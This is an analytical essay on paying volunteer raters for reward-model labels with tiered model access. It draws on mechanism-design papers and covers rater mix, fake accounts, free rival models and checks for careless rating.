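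The second tier appears in this example because the users fall into distinct groups with different valuations. A rate of 1 unit of contribution for each unit of access keeps the moderate users but covers only two-thirds of the upkeep. A rate of 5 keeps only the keen users but covers five-thirds of it. The two-tier scheme applies the lower rate to the first two-thirds of full access and the higher rate to the remaining third, which covers the upkeep exactly. Norman's fixed fee avoids the problem because Norman assumes that valuations are spread smoothly and meet a further regularity condition, so a slightly lower fee brings in only a few more people.

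The cap may therefore matter less than Madsen and Shmaya suggest. It is probably more useful for a developer to know whether its raters fall into distinct groups. If some use the model for their jobs and others for an occasional recipe, with few people in between, a second tier could be worthwhile even if nobody is near the limit of how much they can rate.

### From recommendations to reward models

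Madsen and Shmaya designed their model with recommender systems in mind, such as those that suggest films on Netflix or music on Spotify. These systems work well when they have data on the current catalogue. When new products arrive, somebody has to try them before the system can predict who will like them. The first people to do so often waste their time, but later users get better recommendations as a result.

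Neither version of the paper applies the model to reward models, but most of the parts carry over.

| In the theory | In a recommender system | In reward modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | The recommendation algorithm | The reward model and the language model trained with it |
| Working | The algorithm knows the current products | The reward model predicts preferences well for the answers that the language model now writes |
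| Breakdown | New products replace familiar ones | A new language model writes different answers, or users start asking for different things |
| Use | Well-chosen recommendations | Good answers from the language model |
| Contribution | Trying and rating untested products | Reading answers and labelling the better one |

The breakdown rate, ρ, then measures how quickly labels go stale. Madsen and Shmaya prove that when members are free to leave, a higher ρ never raises uptime, even if people contribute more. For identical raters, if ρ doubles from 1 to 2 and rating is still worthwhile, each rater's contribution rises from a half to two-thirds, while uptime falls from a half to a third. A developer that released models twice as often could therefore ask more of its volunteers and still have an up-to-date reward model less of the time. AI labels would have the opposite effect, since if they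 made up half of every repair, volunteers would face half the breakdown rate.

A recommender platform can easily adjust a user's access. It can make someone's recommendations less informative, for instance by mixing in products they already know. It can also hide the fact that users are contributing information. A Netflix user doesn't know whether a particular film was recommended because it was a likely match or in order to collect information. Users therefore judge only whether the recommendations are good on the whole, and they accept an occasional bad film as part of the service.

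A chatbot developer can do something similar by occasionally showing two answers to a user's own question and asking which is better. This works less well for the difficult or unpleasant comparisons that developers most need people to make, because users would notice that the text didn't answer their question. The developer has to ask for those labels openly, and a rater can use the model first and leave when asked to rate. The theory assumes that people weigh their total use against their total contributions, so a developer would need to collect labels before granting access, or at least at about the same time.

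The July 2024 version of *Collective Upkeep* (Madsen and Shmaya, 2024) suggests that a platform require a small baseline of feedback from its users and offer a premium tier with better-tailored recommendations to those who give more. The 2025 revision gives less direct advice. It puts more weight on settings that let users choose better recommendations in return for more exposure to untested products, and adds that a few settings may be nearly as good as many.

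For a chatbot, the 2024 advice might mean requiring a few labels each week for ordinary use, and more for the strongest model or a higher usage limit. In the three-type example, users in the baseline tier make two-sevenths of the full contribution and get two-thirds of full access. A third of users still leave, which a developer that depends on a large audience might not accept.

### Where the fit is poor

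A reward model's scores gradually become less reliable as its labels go stale, while the language model it trained keeps answering questions. Madsen and Shmaya instead use a machine that is either working or broken, which they call stylised and defend as a way to get clear results. But this simplification affects what counts as a rater's benefit. Suppose an up-to-date model is worth 5 to someone and an out-of-date one is worth 4. If the developer lets everybody use the old one, the rater gains only 1 from the scheme. If contributing costs 1, their benefit-cost ratio falls from 5 to 1, and a keen user becomes a moderate one. The developer can avoid this only by withholding the old model as well.

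The cap on contributions doesn't fully apply to raters either. In the theory, members can contribute only when the machine is broken and can't store their contributions for later. Raters can label answers at any time, and a developer can keep the labels until it needs them, though they lose value over time. The main limit on volunteers is how many hours they are willing or able to spend. Using this limit instead of the theory's cap changes how much access the scheme can provide in the three-type example, but partial access remains two-thirds of full access.

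The designer's motives are a bigger problem. Madsen and Shmaya assume a designer who wants the users to be as well off as possible. They consider this reasonable for recommenders because they are usually free additions to a shop or subscription, where better recommendations lead to more sales. They add that their methods still work if the designer also values uptime or contributions for their own sake, but the designer's interests then conflict with the users' even when all users are alike. The conflict happens not to matter in the three-type example, because total contributions equal uptime and a developer who only wanted as many labels as possible would choose the same two tiers.

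Norman's 2002 paper compares a benevolent provider with a profit-maximising one and finds that the second charges too much and excludes too many people. Suppose people value access at anything from $0 to $10, evenly spread, and upkeep costs $1.60 per person, including those who stay out. A $2 fee keeps 80% of them and exactly covers the upkeep. A profit-maximiser would charge $5 and keep only half, because that raises $2.50 per person and leaves 90 cents of profit. A profit-maximiser that can also choose how much of the good to supply will generally supply too little. A company that sold its volunteers' labels, or used them mainly to improve a product for other customers, would have similar reasons to set the rating requirement too high.

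Finally, every contribution in the model is genuine. When a member spends an hour on repairs, the designer knows that an hour of repairs was done. A rater, however, can click at random, which takes almost no effort and produces labels that look much like real ones. This undermines the sorting that the tiers depend on. The full tier keeps moderate users out because 0.7 of their time is too much to give for 0.3 of access. If careless rating took a tenth as much time as careful rating, a moderate user could take the full tier and gain 0.3 − 0.07 = 0.23, and the developer would mistake them for one of its keenest raters.

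## Do access tiers reward raters with high costs?

Even if every rater is careful, the full tier doesn't go to the people who give up the most. It goes to those who do the most rating, and they choose to do it because the access is worth more to them than the effort. In the three-type example, the full tier suits only someone with a benefit-cost ratio of at least 5, while the partial tier, which gives 0.2 of access for 0.2 of rating, requires a ratio of at least 1. If rating became twice as costly for a moderate user, that user would get 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 from the partial tier and leave.

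### What the tiers offer a specialist

Suppose mathematicians replace the moderate users. They gain 5 from the model, as keen users do, but full-time rating also costs them 5 because they get the proofs, which are slow to check. Their ratio is still 1, so they also belong in the partial tier in Madsen and Shmaya's scheme, but the best terms for that tier are different.

An hour of rating is now five times as burdensome for a mathematician as for anyone else, so a designer who cares about the users' welfare reduces the contribution required for the partial tier. The best reduction is large enough that casual users join too. If the tier gives access r for a contribution p, casual users will contribute at most 0.1r. Asking for all of that is best, because the extra uptime benefits the group slightly more than the rating burdens it. With two types in the tier, balance requires 3Q = (1 − Q) +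 2p, so Q = 0.25 + 0.05r. Keen users must do at least as well in the full tier, so 5Q − (1 − Q) must be at least 5r − p = 4.9r. Solving these gives r ≈ 0.109, p ≈ 0.011 and Q ≈ 0.255.

| | Middle type gains 1, pays 1 | Middle type gains 5, pays 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keen: access, contribution | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.255, 0.745 |
| Middle: access, contribution | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.109, 0.011 |
| Casual: access, contribution | out | 0.109, 0.011 |
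| Keen user's payoff | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Middle user's payoff | 0 | 0.49 |
| Average welfare | 0.267 | 0.341 |

Mathematicians are better off than they would be on the old terms, but only because they do about 95% less rating. Their access falls by nearly half. It has to, because if the partial tier still gave 0.2 of access for so little rating, keen users would get 0.99 from it and abandon the full tier. A designer who knew everyone's type and could tell people what to do would give the mathematicians full access without requiring them to rate.

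This relief also depends on the developer's goodwill. Mathematicians would still accept the old terms, 0.2 of access for 0.2 of rating, even though they gain nothing from them. A developer who only wanted as many labels as possible would keep those terms, because the easier ones reduce total rating by 15%. In the original example, such a developer chose the same tiers as the benevolent designer.

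### Whose preferences does the reward model learn?

Under the gentler terms, keen users supply 97% of the labels, and the mathematicians' share falls from 22% to 1.4%. This change can matter a great deal for a reward model, although it doesn't affect uptime in the theory, where an hour of repairs is equally good whoever does it.

Suppose raters compare a correct but untidy proof with a polished one that contains a mistake. Mathematicians choose the correct proof 95% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 27% of the time. A reward model trained on the pooled labels will score the correct proof higher only if mathematicians supply at least 34% of the labels. If they supply 22%, the correct proof gets 42% of the labels, and if they supply 1.4%, it gets 28%. In both cases the reward model scores the flawed proof higher, so the developer trains the language model to write polished proofs that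 contain mistakes.

Whether a lopsided pool is a problem depends on what the labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) separates three purposes. If raters merely extend the developer's own judgement, it doesn't matter whether they represent anyone. If their labels are evidence, the developer needs a cross-section of people to learn what a community thinks, but competent people to learn whether a proof is right. If raters have some authority of their own, the people whom the terms drive away lose their say in the decisions. Losing mathematicians therefore mostly damages the evidence about facts, while losing the few raters who speak a language damages the evidence about opinions and any claim that the raters represent the users.

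Recent experiments show that the mix of raters changes the trained model, though often by less than one might fear. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), Oh, Deepak and colleagues retrained OpenAssistant's reward model separately on labels from each of seven countries. They measured how often each version agreed with other raters from the same country. Average agreement rose from 58.6% to 62.1%. For Mexico it rose from 51.6%, barely better than chance, to 60.9%, but for South Africa it fell from 64.1% to 61.8%. So a general reward model can serve a group missing from its raters badly, and adding that group's labels usually helps, but not always.

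Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who judged answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. The researchers then trained separate language models directly, without a reward model, on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Another AI model, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time, scored the trained models' answers. Across seven base models, training on women's ratings produced answers that scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than training on men's. Training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 relative to no training, about seven times as much. Replacing one group entirely with another therefore had a modest effect, and a tier scheme would usually change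 the mix of raters less than that.

The mix of raters can also change in ways that demographic categories miss. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) analysed two datasets in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* and found that dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

These experiments sorted raters by background or consistency, not by how much rating cost them, so the effect of losing specialists is a guess. It is probably small for questions of tone and larger for technical questions, where other raters can't spot mistakes.

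### Can the developer correct for the missing raters?

The simplest correction is to give the rare labels more weight, though this can't help if a group gave no labels. To make the mathematicians' 1.4% of labels count as a third of the total, each of their labels has to count as much as 35 ordinary ones, including any given carelessly. Survey statisticians estimate the effective sample size by dividing the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. By that formula, 1,000 labels weighted this way carry about as much information as 120 equally weighted ones.

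Reweighting requires the developer to know which group each rater belongs to and how much each group should count. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this requirement by inferring from the comparisons which population shares are possible. But people who left the scheme made no comparisons, so their share can't be recovered this way.

Oh and colleagues give a label less weight the more strongly it contradicts the general reward model, without using any information about the rater's expertise. At their formula's middle setting, a label that goes against a gap of one point gets a weight of e^−1, or 0.37. This cuts the label's force on the reward model from the earlier 0.73 to 0.27, the same as that of a label that agrees with a one-point gap. The method protects the model from mistakes, and it restored South Africa's agreement to 64.8%. But average agreement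 was 61.1%, lower than with ordinary retraining, and it only reached 63.4% when the researchers also tuned the settings and discarded many of the labels that the general model already predicted. The danger for specialists is that the method treats a mathematician who spots an error everyone else missed the same way as a rater who clicked the wrong button.

Another approach is to estimate how each rater differs from the average. *PEBS* (2026) does this with partial pooling, a statistical method that pulls each rater's estimate toward the average, but less so as evidence about that rater accumulates. In a textbook version, a rater with n labels keeps n/(n + k) of their measured difference, where k depends on how noisy the labels are. If k is 20, a rater with 500 labels keeps 96% of it and a rater with 10 labels keeps a third. The developer needs only a record of who gave which label, but the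 method treats people who rate little, such as mathematicians in the partial tier, as nearly average.

The developer probably can't fill the gap by using what it knows about a rater's background. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained language models to predict individual people's ratings. The training improved predictions, but the demographic details didn't contribute, according to *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), which proposes a different design meant to do better. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) used prompts to tell existing reward models whose view to take, and found that this was not enough to overcome their poor agreement with several demographic groups.

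Developers can easily improve training, without knowing anything about the raters, by keeping every rating instead of only the majority's verdict. When raters disagreed, Ali and colleagues got a toxicity reduction of 0.242 by training on every rating, but only 0.158 by training on the majority's verdict. If two other raters outvote a mathematician, a majority vote discards the rating the developer most needed. Keeping every rating preserves it, but can't supply ratings that nobody gave.

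### Different terms for different raters

The developer could instead try to keep these raters by offering better terms. *Optimal Membership Design* (Dworczak, Reuter and colleagues, 2024) studies clubs whose value to each member depends on who else joins. A club's designer can see some traits, such as occupation, but not how much each person values membership. The best scheme sets separate prices for each visible group, sometimes with several tiers within a group.

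Suppose the members of one group value access at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $10. A company maximizing revenue would normally charge them $5. If each new member also adds $6 to the company's revenue by making the club more attractive to others, the best price falls to $2. If each adds $10, the group gets in free.

This doesn't carry over directly to rating, because raters get access by providing labels instead of money. A valuable club member contributes by being present, so a discount costs the company only money, but a mathematician who uses a chatbot without rating anything contributes nothing to the reward model. Requiring fewer labels from mathematicians would reduce what the developer wants from them, so it makes more sense to give them more access for each label.

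Suppose the developer can verify who is a mathematician, and casual users stay out. Mathematicians will contribute up to Q in return for full access, and keen users can no longer pose as them. Balance then requires 3Q = (1 − Q) + Q, so uptime is one third. Mathematicians get full access and supply a third of the labels, which is almost enough to make the reward model score the correct proof higher, but their payoff is back to zero. Using verification to get more labels from mathematicians conflicts with using it to spare them the work.

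A developer can easily verify people's language from what they write. Verifying expertise requires a test or a credential, and neither would show how long a particular person spends on a proof. Dworczak and colleagues also assume that the designer knows how valuations are distributed within each group and how much each group benefits the others.

They consider a designer who may not use a trait, such as a college that wants a diverse class but can't consider applicants' backgrounds. The college can offer a choice between certain admission at a high price and a lottery for cheaper places. Poorer students tend to choose the lottery, so the college gets some of the diversity it wants without asking about their backgrounds. This works only if the hidden trait is correlated with willingness to pay. In the mathematicians' example, the partial tier attracts both mathematicians and casual users,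 so the developer can't tell them apart by their choice of tier.

### Asking for more volunteers than the task needs

In *The multiple-volunteers principle*, Goldlücke and Tröger study how a group can assign an unpleasant task without paying anyone. Everyone decides at the same time whether to volunteer. If enough people volunteer, one of them is chosen at random to do the task. If too few do, the task goes to someone who didn't volunteer.

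Suppose a large group needs one label on a pair of proofs, and a random member must provide it if too few people volunteer. A mathematician's label is worth 10 cents to every member and an average member's label 4 cents, while labeling costs 20 cents of effort. If one volunteer is enough, a mathematician who expects no others will decline, because she would spend 20 cents to gain 6. If the rule requires four volunteers, her answer makes the difference when exactly three others have said yes. Volunteering is then worthwhile, because moving the task from a random member to a mathematician gains her 6 cents, while her one-in-four chance of doing the work costs her 5 cents on average.

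Goldlücke and Tröger prove that when a group requires at least two volunteers, and at least two fewer than its total membership, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone expects to do better than if the group had picked someone at random. If a large group requires enough volunteers, the task almost certainly goes to someone close to the best suited. The organiser needs only a yes or no from each person, but choosing the best number of volunteers to require takes a rough idea of the costs and benefits.

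On a public chatbot the threshold could be very high. Suppose a rating takes 10 cents of effort, as in the earlier example of 1,000 users. If a specialist's label were worth 0.1 cent more to each user than an average one, then by the calculation above there would have to be more than 100 volunteers for every label.

The rule also fails if people care only about avoiding the task, since Goldlücke and Tröger show that no rule then does better than choosing at random. If people also care about the result but differ only in how much they mind the work, the rule favours those who mind it least, and a tier scheme already has plenty of these raters. It selects specialists only when people differ mainly in how well they can do the task. The rule also requires whoever is chosen to do the task, even someone who said no, but a chatbot user can close the tab. It has a better chance of working in a small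 team of volunteers who know each other, such as the speakers of one language, because refusing would at least be awkward.

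## What access can a developer withhold?

With tiered access, a developer threatens to give people less of the model if they rate less. The threat won't motivate them if they can easily get the same thing elsewhere, and it is wasteful if the developer loses more by withholding something than it gains from the extra labels. Developers could withhold several things, which differ a lot on both counts.

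### Limits, queues and early models

The most obvious option is to limit how much people can use the chatbot. In Madsen and Shmaya's model, restricting access saves nothing directly, but a cap on chatbot messages saves the developer money because every answer takes computing time. However, the cap only matters to people who reach it. Someone who asks for two recipes a week won't rate anything to raise a limit of fifty messages a day, and people who do reach the limit can open a second account.

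A developer can withhold speed with little loss when its servers are busy, because some users have to wait anyway and serving raters first only changes which ones. At quiet times, the developer would have to delay answers on purpose, which saves nothing. A second account doesn't make an answer arrive sooner, but people can split a large job between accounts or do something else while they wait. A queue bothers someone who chats back and forth all day much more than someone who leaves a programming task running overnight.

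Limits on early access to new models are harder to evade, as long as each account has to earn that access. During the delay, everyone else goes without the benefits of the new model, and the developer loses sales. In return, the developer gets ratings of the newest kind of answer, for which it has the fewest labels. The reward ends when the model is released to everyone, or sooner if a rival releases something as good.

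Personal settings, such as a preferred tone or a memory of past conversations, are a weaker reward. Withholding them saves the developer little money, and users can paste the same instructions at the start of every chat. A model adjusted to one person's past ratings would be harder to copy. It would improve as that person rated more, and would be less useful to anyone who borrowed the account. But the developer would have to keep a detailed record of that person's preferences, which would further reduce their privacy.

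Finally, the developer can give some people a worse model. It can serve them a smaller one, which saves computing time, or deliberately damage a good one, which saves nothing and may lose users' trust if they find out. Users can't get around this by opening extra accounts, because more access to a weak model doesn't make it any better. The easiest way around it is to use another company's model.

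### Repaying data with a better model

Machine-learning researchers have studied this last option most closely, usually for organisations that pool their data. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without handing over their raw data. *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) proposes "accuracy shaping", in which contributors receive a more or less accurate model depending on how much data they contribute.

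Suppose eight hospitals want the same diagnostic model. A model trained on m scans has an accuracy of 1 − 2/√m, and each hospital values a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy at the cost of collecting one scan. A hospital working alone stops at 100 scans and 80% accuracy, because another scan would cost more than the added accuracy is worth. If a central server gives every hospital the model trained on all the scans, the eight still collect only 100 between them, because each would rather let the others collect more.

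Accuracy shaping changes this as follows:

1. The server announces the rule before anyone collects data.
2. A hospital that gives 100 scans or fewer gets a model trained only on its own scans.
3. For each scan beyond 100, the server raises the accuracy of that hospital's model by slightly more than the scan cost. A hospital that gives 200 scans gets about 90% accuracy.
4. When this rising accuracy reaches that of the model trained on everyone's scans, the hospital gets that model.

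In this example, each hospital keeps collecting until it has about 256 scans, and all eight get the full model, which is nearly 96% accurate. The server therefore never has to carry out its threat. But the hospitals are no better off than before, because the extra collecting cancels out everything they gain from the better model. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the rule has a single equilibrium, and that no other rule collects more data while leaving every contributor at least as well off as it would be alone.

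The guarantee holds only if the server has information on what data costs each contributor. Without this information, the best rule gives contributors with high costs a worse model, which stops others from posing as them. The restricted access in Madsen and Shmaya's partial tier serves the same purpose.

Karimireddy and colleagues treat every data point as equally useful. In *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead base rewards on how much the data reduces uncertainty about the model. In one of their examples, two parties, A and B, have data worth 7 and 5 separately but only 8 together, because it overlaps. A adds 7 if it joins first and 3 if it joins second, so its average contribution, called its Shapley value, is 5. B adds 5 or 1, so its Shapley value is 3.

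The party with the higher Shapley value gets the full model, worth 8. If rewards were strictly proportional, the other party would get three-fifths of that, or 4.8, which is less than the 5 it could get from its own data. Sim and colleagues therefore raise the fraction to a power below 1. A power of 0.9 gives the second party 5.05, enough to keep it participating, and a power of 0.5 gives it 6.2. A power of zero gives both parties the full model, which removes the reward for contributing. The server produces a model of the right quality for each party by adding random noise to the other parties' data before training.

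That scheme assumes that everyone submits honest data. Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* that a party could raise its reward by submitting the same data several times. They score each party's data against test data that the parties never see, and prove that, for a certain class of statistical models, a party then gets the highest expected reward by being honest if the others are honest too. The guarantee is weaker when rewards are capped. In one experiment with a cap, a party that submitted three copies of its data got the same maximum reward as an honest one. Access is always capped, because nobody can get more than full use of the best model.

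*Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 2026) proposes that each pair of parties swap equal amounts of data, which avoids weakening any model. If three laboratories collect 100, 60 and 20 items, they end up with 180, 140 and 60. This could suit research groups that want each other's labels, but most raters want to use a model and have no use for a file of labels.

Accuracy shaping only partly suits raters. A developer can train a separate model for each of eight hospitals but not for each of a million users, so it would have to offer a few versions. Raters also have different alternatives from hospitals. A hospital can train a model on its own data, but a rater can't train anything useful on a hundred labels and will compare the reward with whatever other companies offer.

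### Credits instead of fixed tiers

A tier gives people the same access every week, whether they need it or not. Artificial credits let them save access for when it matters most. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (Onyeze, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses credits for resources that many people can use at once, such as data from a telescope.

Suppose a developer can open an unreleased model to volunteers for 26 weeks of the year. Each week of access costs one credit, and the developer divides 26 credits among the volunteers at the start. The volunteers bid each week, and a cost-sharing rule decides who gets in. One rule splits the cost equally, drops anyone who bid less than their share, and splits it again among the rest. If three volunteers bid 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, the third drops out and the other two pay 0.5 each. Letting the third in would cost nothing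 extra, but then everyone would be tempted to bid low and leave the others to pay. If no group of bidders can cover the cost, the model stays closed that week.

Unspent credits are worthless at the end of the year, so a volunteer has no reason to bid the true value of access. A sensible approach is to divide that value by a fixed number and bid the result, choosing the number so that the credits run out just as the year ends. Onyeze and colleagues prove that with a suitable cost-sharing rule there is an approximate equilibrium in which everyone bids this way, meaning that nobody can gain more than a negligible amount by switching strategies.

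They also prove a limit on how badly this equilibrium can treat any group. If some of the volunteers took their own share of the credits and chose their own weeks, they could not make every member more than Hₙ times as well off as in the equilibrium, apart from a small error that shrinks as the number of rounds grows. Here n is the number of volunteers and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. With three volunteers, Hₙ is about 1.8, which is a useful guarantee. With 1,000, it is about 7.5, so the result does not rule out a group whose members could all be seven times as well off on their own.

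Worse equilibria can also exist. If other people spend their credits too quickly, saving becomes pointless because nobody is left to share the cost. A bigger difficulty for rating is that the organiser hands out credits in fixed shares, whereas a developer would want people to earn them by labelling. The theorem doesn't cover budgets that depend on how much work people choose to do.

### One person, many accounts

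If every new account came with free credits, someone could open ten accounts and get ten times the credits. Computer scientists call such fake identities Sybils. *On the optimality of Shapley value mechanism for funding public excludable goods* (Mazorra, 2024) shows that people can use them to manipulate the standard cost-sharing rules, including the equal split described above.

The manipulation isn't always harmful. Suppose two people value a good at 0.7 and 0.4, and it costs 1. An equal share is 0.5, so the second person drops out, the first can't pay alone, and neither gets anything. If the first person opens another account, the cost splits three ways. That person pays 0.67 for something worth 0.7, the second pays 0.33 for something worth 0.4, and both are better off. Mazorra proves that the equal split keeps its worst-case guarantee even when people use fake accounts. Rules that remove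 any reason to use them can do far worse. With 100 people, and a rule that always covers its costs, the worst-case loss is more than 50 times the lowest possible, compared with about 5 times for the equal split. (The loss counts both the cost of the good and the value lost by people who are shut out.)

Fake accounts do little damage there because each one does its share of the rating. In a tier scheme they can do serious damage, because the lower tier requires less rating for each unit of access. In the three-type example, a keen user spends 0.7 of their time rating to get full access of 0.3, a net gain of 0.8. With two accounts in the partial tier, they would get the same 0.3 for only 0.4 of their time, a net gain of 1.1. If all the keen users did this, the group would supply only two-thirds of the labels needed to maintain the original uptime.

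Extra accounts help users only when the tiers differ in how much use they allow. If the lower tier instead offers a weaker model, people have a reason to share a top-tier account. Two keen users who shared one and split the rating work would each gain 1.15, and the developer would lose half their labels. A developer that withholds its best model therefore also needs to limit how much each account can use it.

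Google already guards against extra accounts in its service for programmers who use its Gemini models. Limits apply to a whole billing account, and customers reach higher tiers through total spending and account age, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that reproduces Google's documentation. A volunteer scheme could similarly base its tiers on account age and past ratings. A second account would then take as long to build up as the first, but honest newcomers would also have to wait.

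### Access in return for data

Some companies already exchange access for data, though not for ratings. OpenAI gives certain organisations free daily use of its models if they share what they send and receive. According to OpenAI's *Good News! Extended* (2025), the offer began in December 2024 and provided up to 1 million tokens a day on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Organisations in the two lowest usage tiers got a quarter of those amounts.

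The programme was due to end in April 2025, but OpenAI extended it and says it will give 30 days' notice before ending it. In *Are GPT 5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna enrolled for complimentary daily tokens?*, a thread on the company's forum, a user posted a reply from a GPT-5.6 model whose billing record listed OpenAI as the payer.

Google gives users who contribute data less access than those who pay, whereas a rating scheme gives the biggest contributors the most. Paying customers get higher limits and more advanced models, and Google promises in its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* not to use their prompts or the model's responses to improve its products. It makes no such promise to free users.

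Sharing data also takes less effort than rating replies. An organisation changes a setting once and then carries on as usual, so its main burden is the loss of privacy. The developer learns what people ask and how its model replies, but not which of two replies is better. OpenAI's offer suggests that some organisations will share their data in exchange for access. It provides little evidence about whether people will work for access, as raters did on Midjourney, an image generator, and Yupp, a site for comparing chatbots.

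### What a free rival does to the scheme

Anyone who can use a good model for nothing has less reason to rate. To see how much less, suppose a rival's free model gives each person in the three-type example the full benefit of use, but only for a share s of the time. People choose either the rival or the scheme. The participation constraint is now

R·u − P·c ≥ s·u,

so members must gain at least as much from the scheme as from the free model.

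The developer has to respond as it did when it offered a free tier itself, by asking moderate users to rate less and giving keen users better terms. Under the constraints, the highest possible uptime is 0.30 − 0.5s, with moderate users contributing 0.20 − 2s.

| Free model's share, s | Highest uptime | Partial tier: access, contribution | Keen user's gain from the scheme | Keen user's gain from the free model |
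|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.15, 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Above 0.10 | none | none | none | 5s |

At s = 0.1, moderate users no longer rate. Keen users do all the rating and gain only as much as they would from the free model. At higher values of s, keen users leave too, and no volunteer scheme is feasible. Users can prefer the free model even with a third of the original scheme's uptime because it requires no work.

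The exact threshold depends on the example. If the developer knew everyone's type, it could keep the scheme going until s reached about 0.15. If half the repairs came from AI labels, the threshold would rise to 0.28. But people won't rate in exchange for access to a model that is useful to them less often than a free one, however little they mind rating.

In 2026, free models surely deliver far more than a tenth of the benefit for most everyday uses. People can use free chatbots, Google's free tier and Arena. They can also download open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run. These models are somewhat behind the best commercial ones, and running a large one takes expensive hardware, but other companies can host them cheaply. Once a model is published, nobody can withdraw the copies people already have.

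A developer can therefore expect volunteers to work only for the benefit its model offers beyond the free ones. A free model that provided four-fifths of the benefit would turn keen users into moderate ones, just as free access to an out-of-date model did in the earlier example. The scheme's best prospects are people whose tasks the free models still can't handle, such as mathematicians checking difficult proofs, but these people also tend to find rating the most burdensome.

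## Does earning access make raters answer carefully?

Madsen and Shmaya's tiers remove a keen user's reason to pose as a casual one in order to rate less. But they do nothing to stop that user from taking the full tier and then giving worthless labels by clicking at random. The theory assumes that every contribution is real.

If the developer grants access based only on the number of labels, more valuable access encourages raters to submit more labels, not to answer more carefully. The developer has to check the labels and make access depend on the result.

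### When careful rating pays

Suppose a tier is worth B to a rater, who gets it only by passing some checks. A careful rater passes with probability a and spends c on the work, for an average gain of a·B − c. A careless rater passes with probability g and spends k, for an average gain of g·B − k. Careful work is the better choice if

(a − g)·B ≥ c − k.

The left side is the extra chance of getting the tier multiplied by what the tier is worth, and the right side is the effort a rater saves by answering carelessly.

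Developers can check raters' work with golden questions, which are test items with known answers mixed in with the ordinary ones. Suppose there are ten, each with two choices, and a rater must get at least seven right to earn access. Someone clicking at random passes 17% of the time, while a careful rater who gets 80% of such questions right passes 88% of the time, a difference of 71 percentage points. If careful work takes 1 unit of effort and random clicking takes 0.1, the extra 0.9 units are worthwhile only if B, the value of access to the rater, is at least 0.9/0.71, or about 1.27 units.

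In the three-type example, keen users easily meet this condition, since the full tier is worth 1.5 to them and takes 0.7 in effort to earn. Moderate users don't, because the partial tier is worth 0.2 to them and takes 0.2 in effort, and a tier that people are barely willing to join leaves no surplus to reward care. With these checks, moderate users would lose 0.024 on average by rating carefully and gain 0.014 by clicking at random, so they would join and click at random.

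The checks also make keen users prefer the partial tier. They were indifferent between the two tiers before, but a careful rater now fails 12% of the time, and failing loses them more in the full tier because that tier is worth more. Keen users would get 0.62 from the full tier and 0.68 from the partial one, so the developer would have to ask a little less of them to keep them in the full tier.

A longer test gives raters more reason to answer carefully. With thirty golden questions and a pass mark of twenty, random clickers pass 5% of the time and careful raters 97%, and the minimum B falls to 0.97. Anyone willing to answer carefully to join the tier would then prefer doing so to clicking at random. The longer test also protects against repeated attempts. If raters who fail the ten-question test can simply start again, a random clicker passes after about six tries, with a total effort of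 0.58, while a careful rater needs 1.14 on average. With thirty questions, the random clicker would need about 2.

### How careless are volunteers now?

Arena's visitors don't have to vote to use the models, so careless votes are probably rarer there than they would be in a scheme that gave access in exchange for votes.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how much careless votes could change model rankings by replacing some of 55,000 Arena votes with random ones. With 10% random votes, two of the three models they followed moved five places and the third did not move. They had no way to estimate how many real votes are careless.

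Later work on other sites gives some idea of how many votes are careless. *SciArena* (2025) describes a platform where researchers compare answers to questions about the scientific literature. Its organisers reviewed 133 community votes and judged 9% wrong and 17% debatable. A random vote between two answers is right half the time, so if every wrong vote came from random clicking, about a fifth of the votes would be careless. Some of the wrong votes were surely honest mistakes, which would make the true share lower.

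*RSI Arena* (2026) reports on a similar site that ran for four days at a conference and online. Voters passed 100 of 102 attention checks, in which one of the two answers was off-topic. But the organisers counted only 1,291 of the 1,685 ordinary votes, after removing noisy votes and votes from people who hadn't had time to read both answers. An off-topic answer is easy to spot at a glance, so these checks only catch people who don't look at the answers at all.

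There is also some evidence that Arena's voters did not become less attentive over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. If attention had declined, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes would have drifted towards half, but in 2024 it stayed flat. The share of "both are bad" votes for the same pairs did rise, by 1.7 percentage points a month, so voters' standards went up. This gives developers a reason to ask raters which answer is better rather than whether an answer is good enough, since "good enough" labels go out of date even if the answers don't change.

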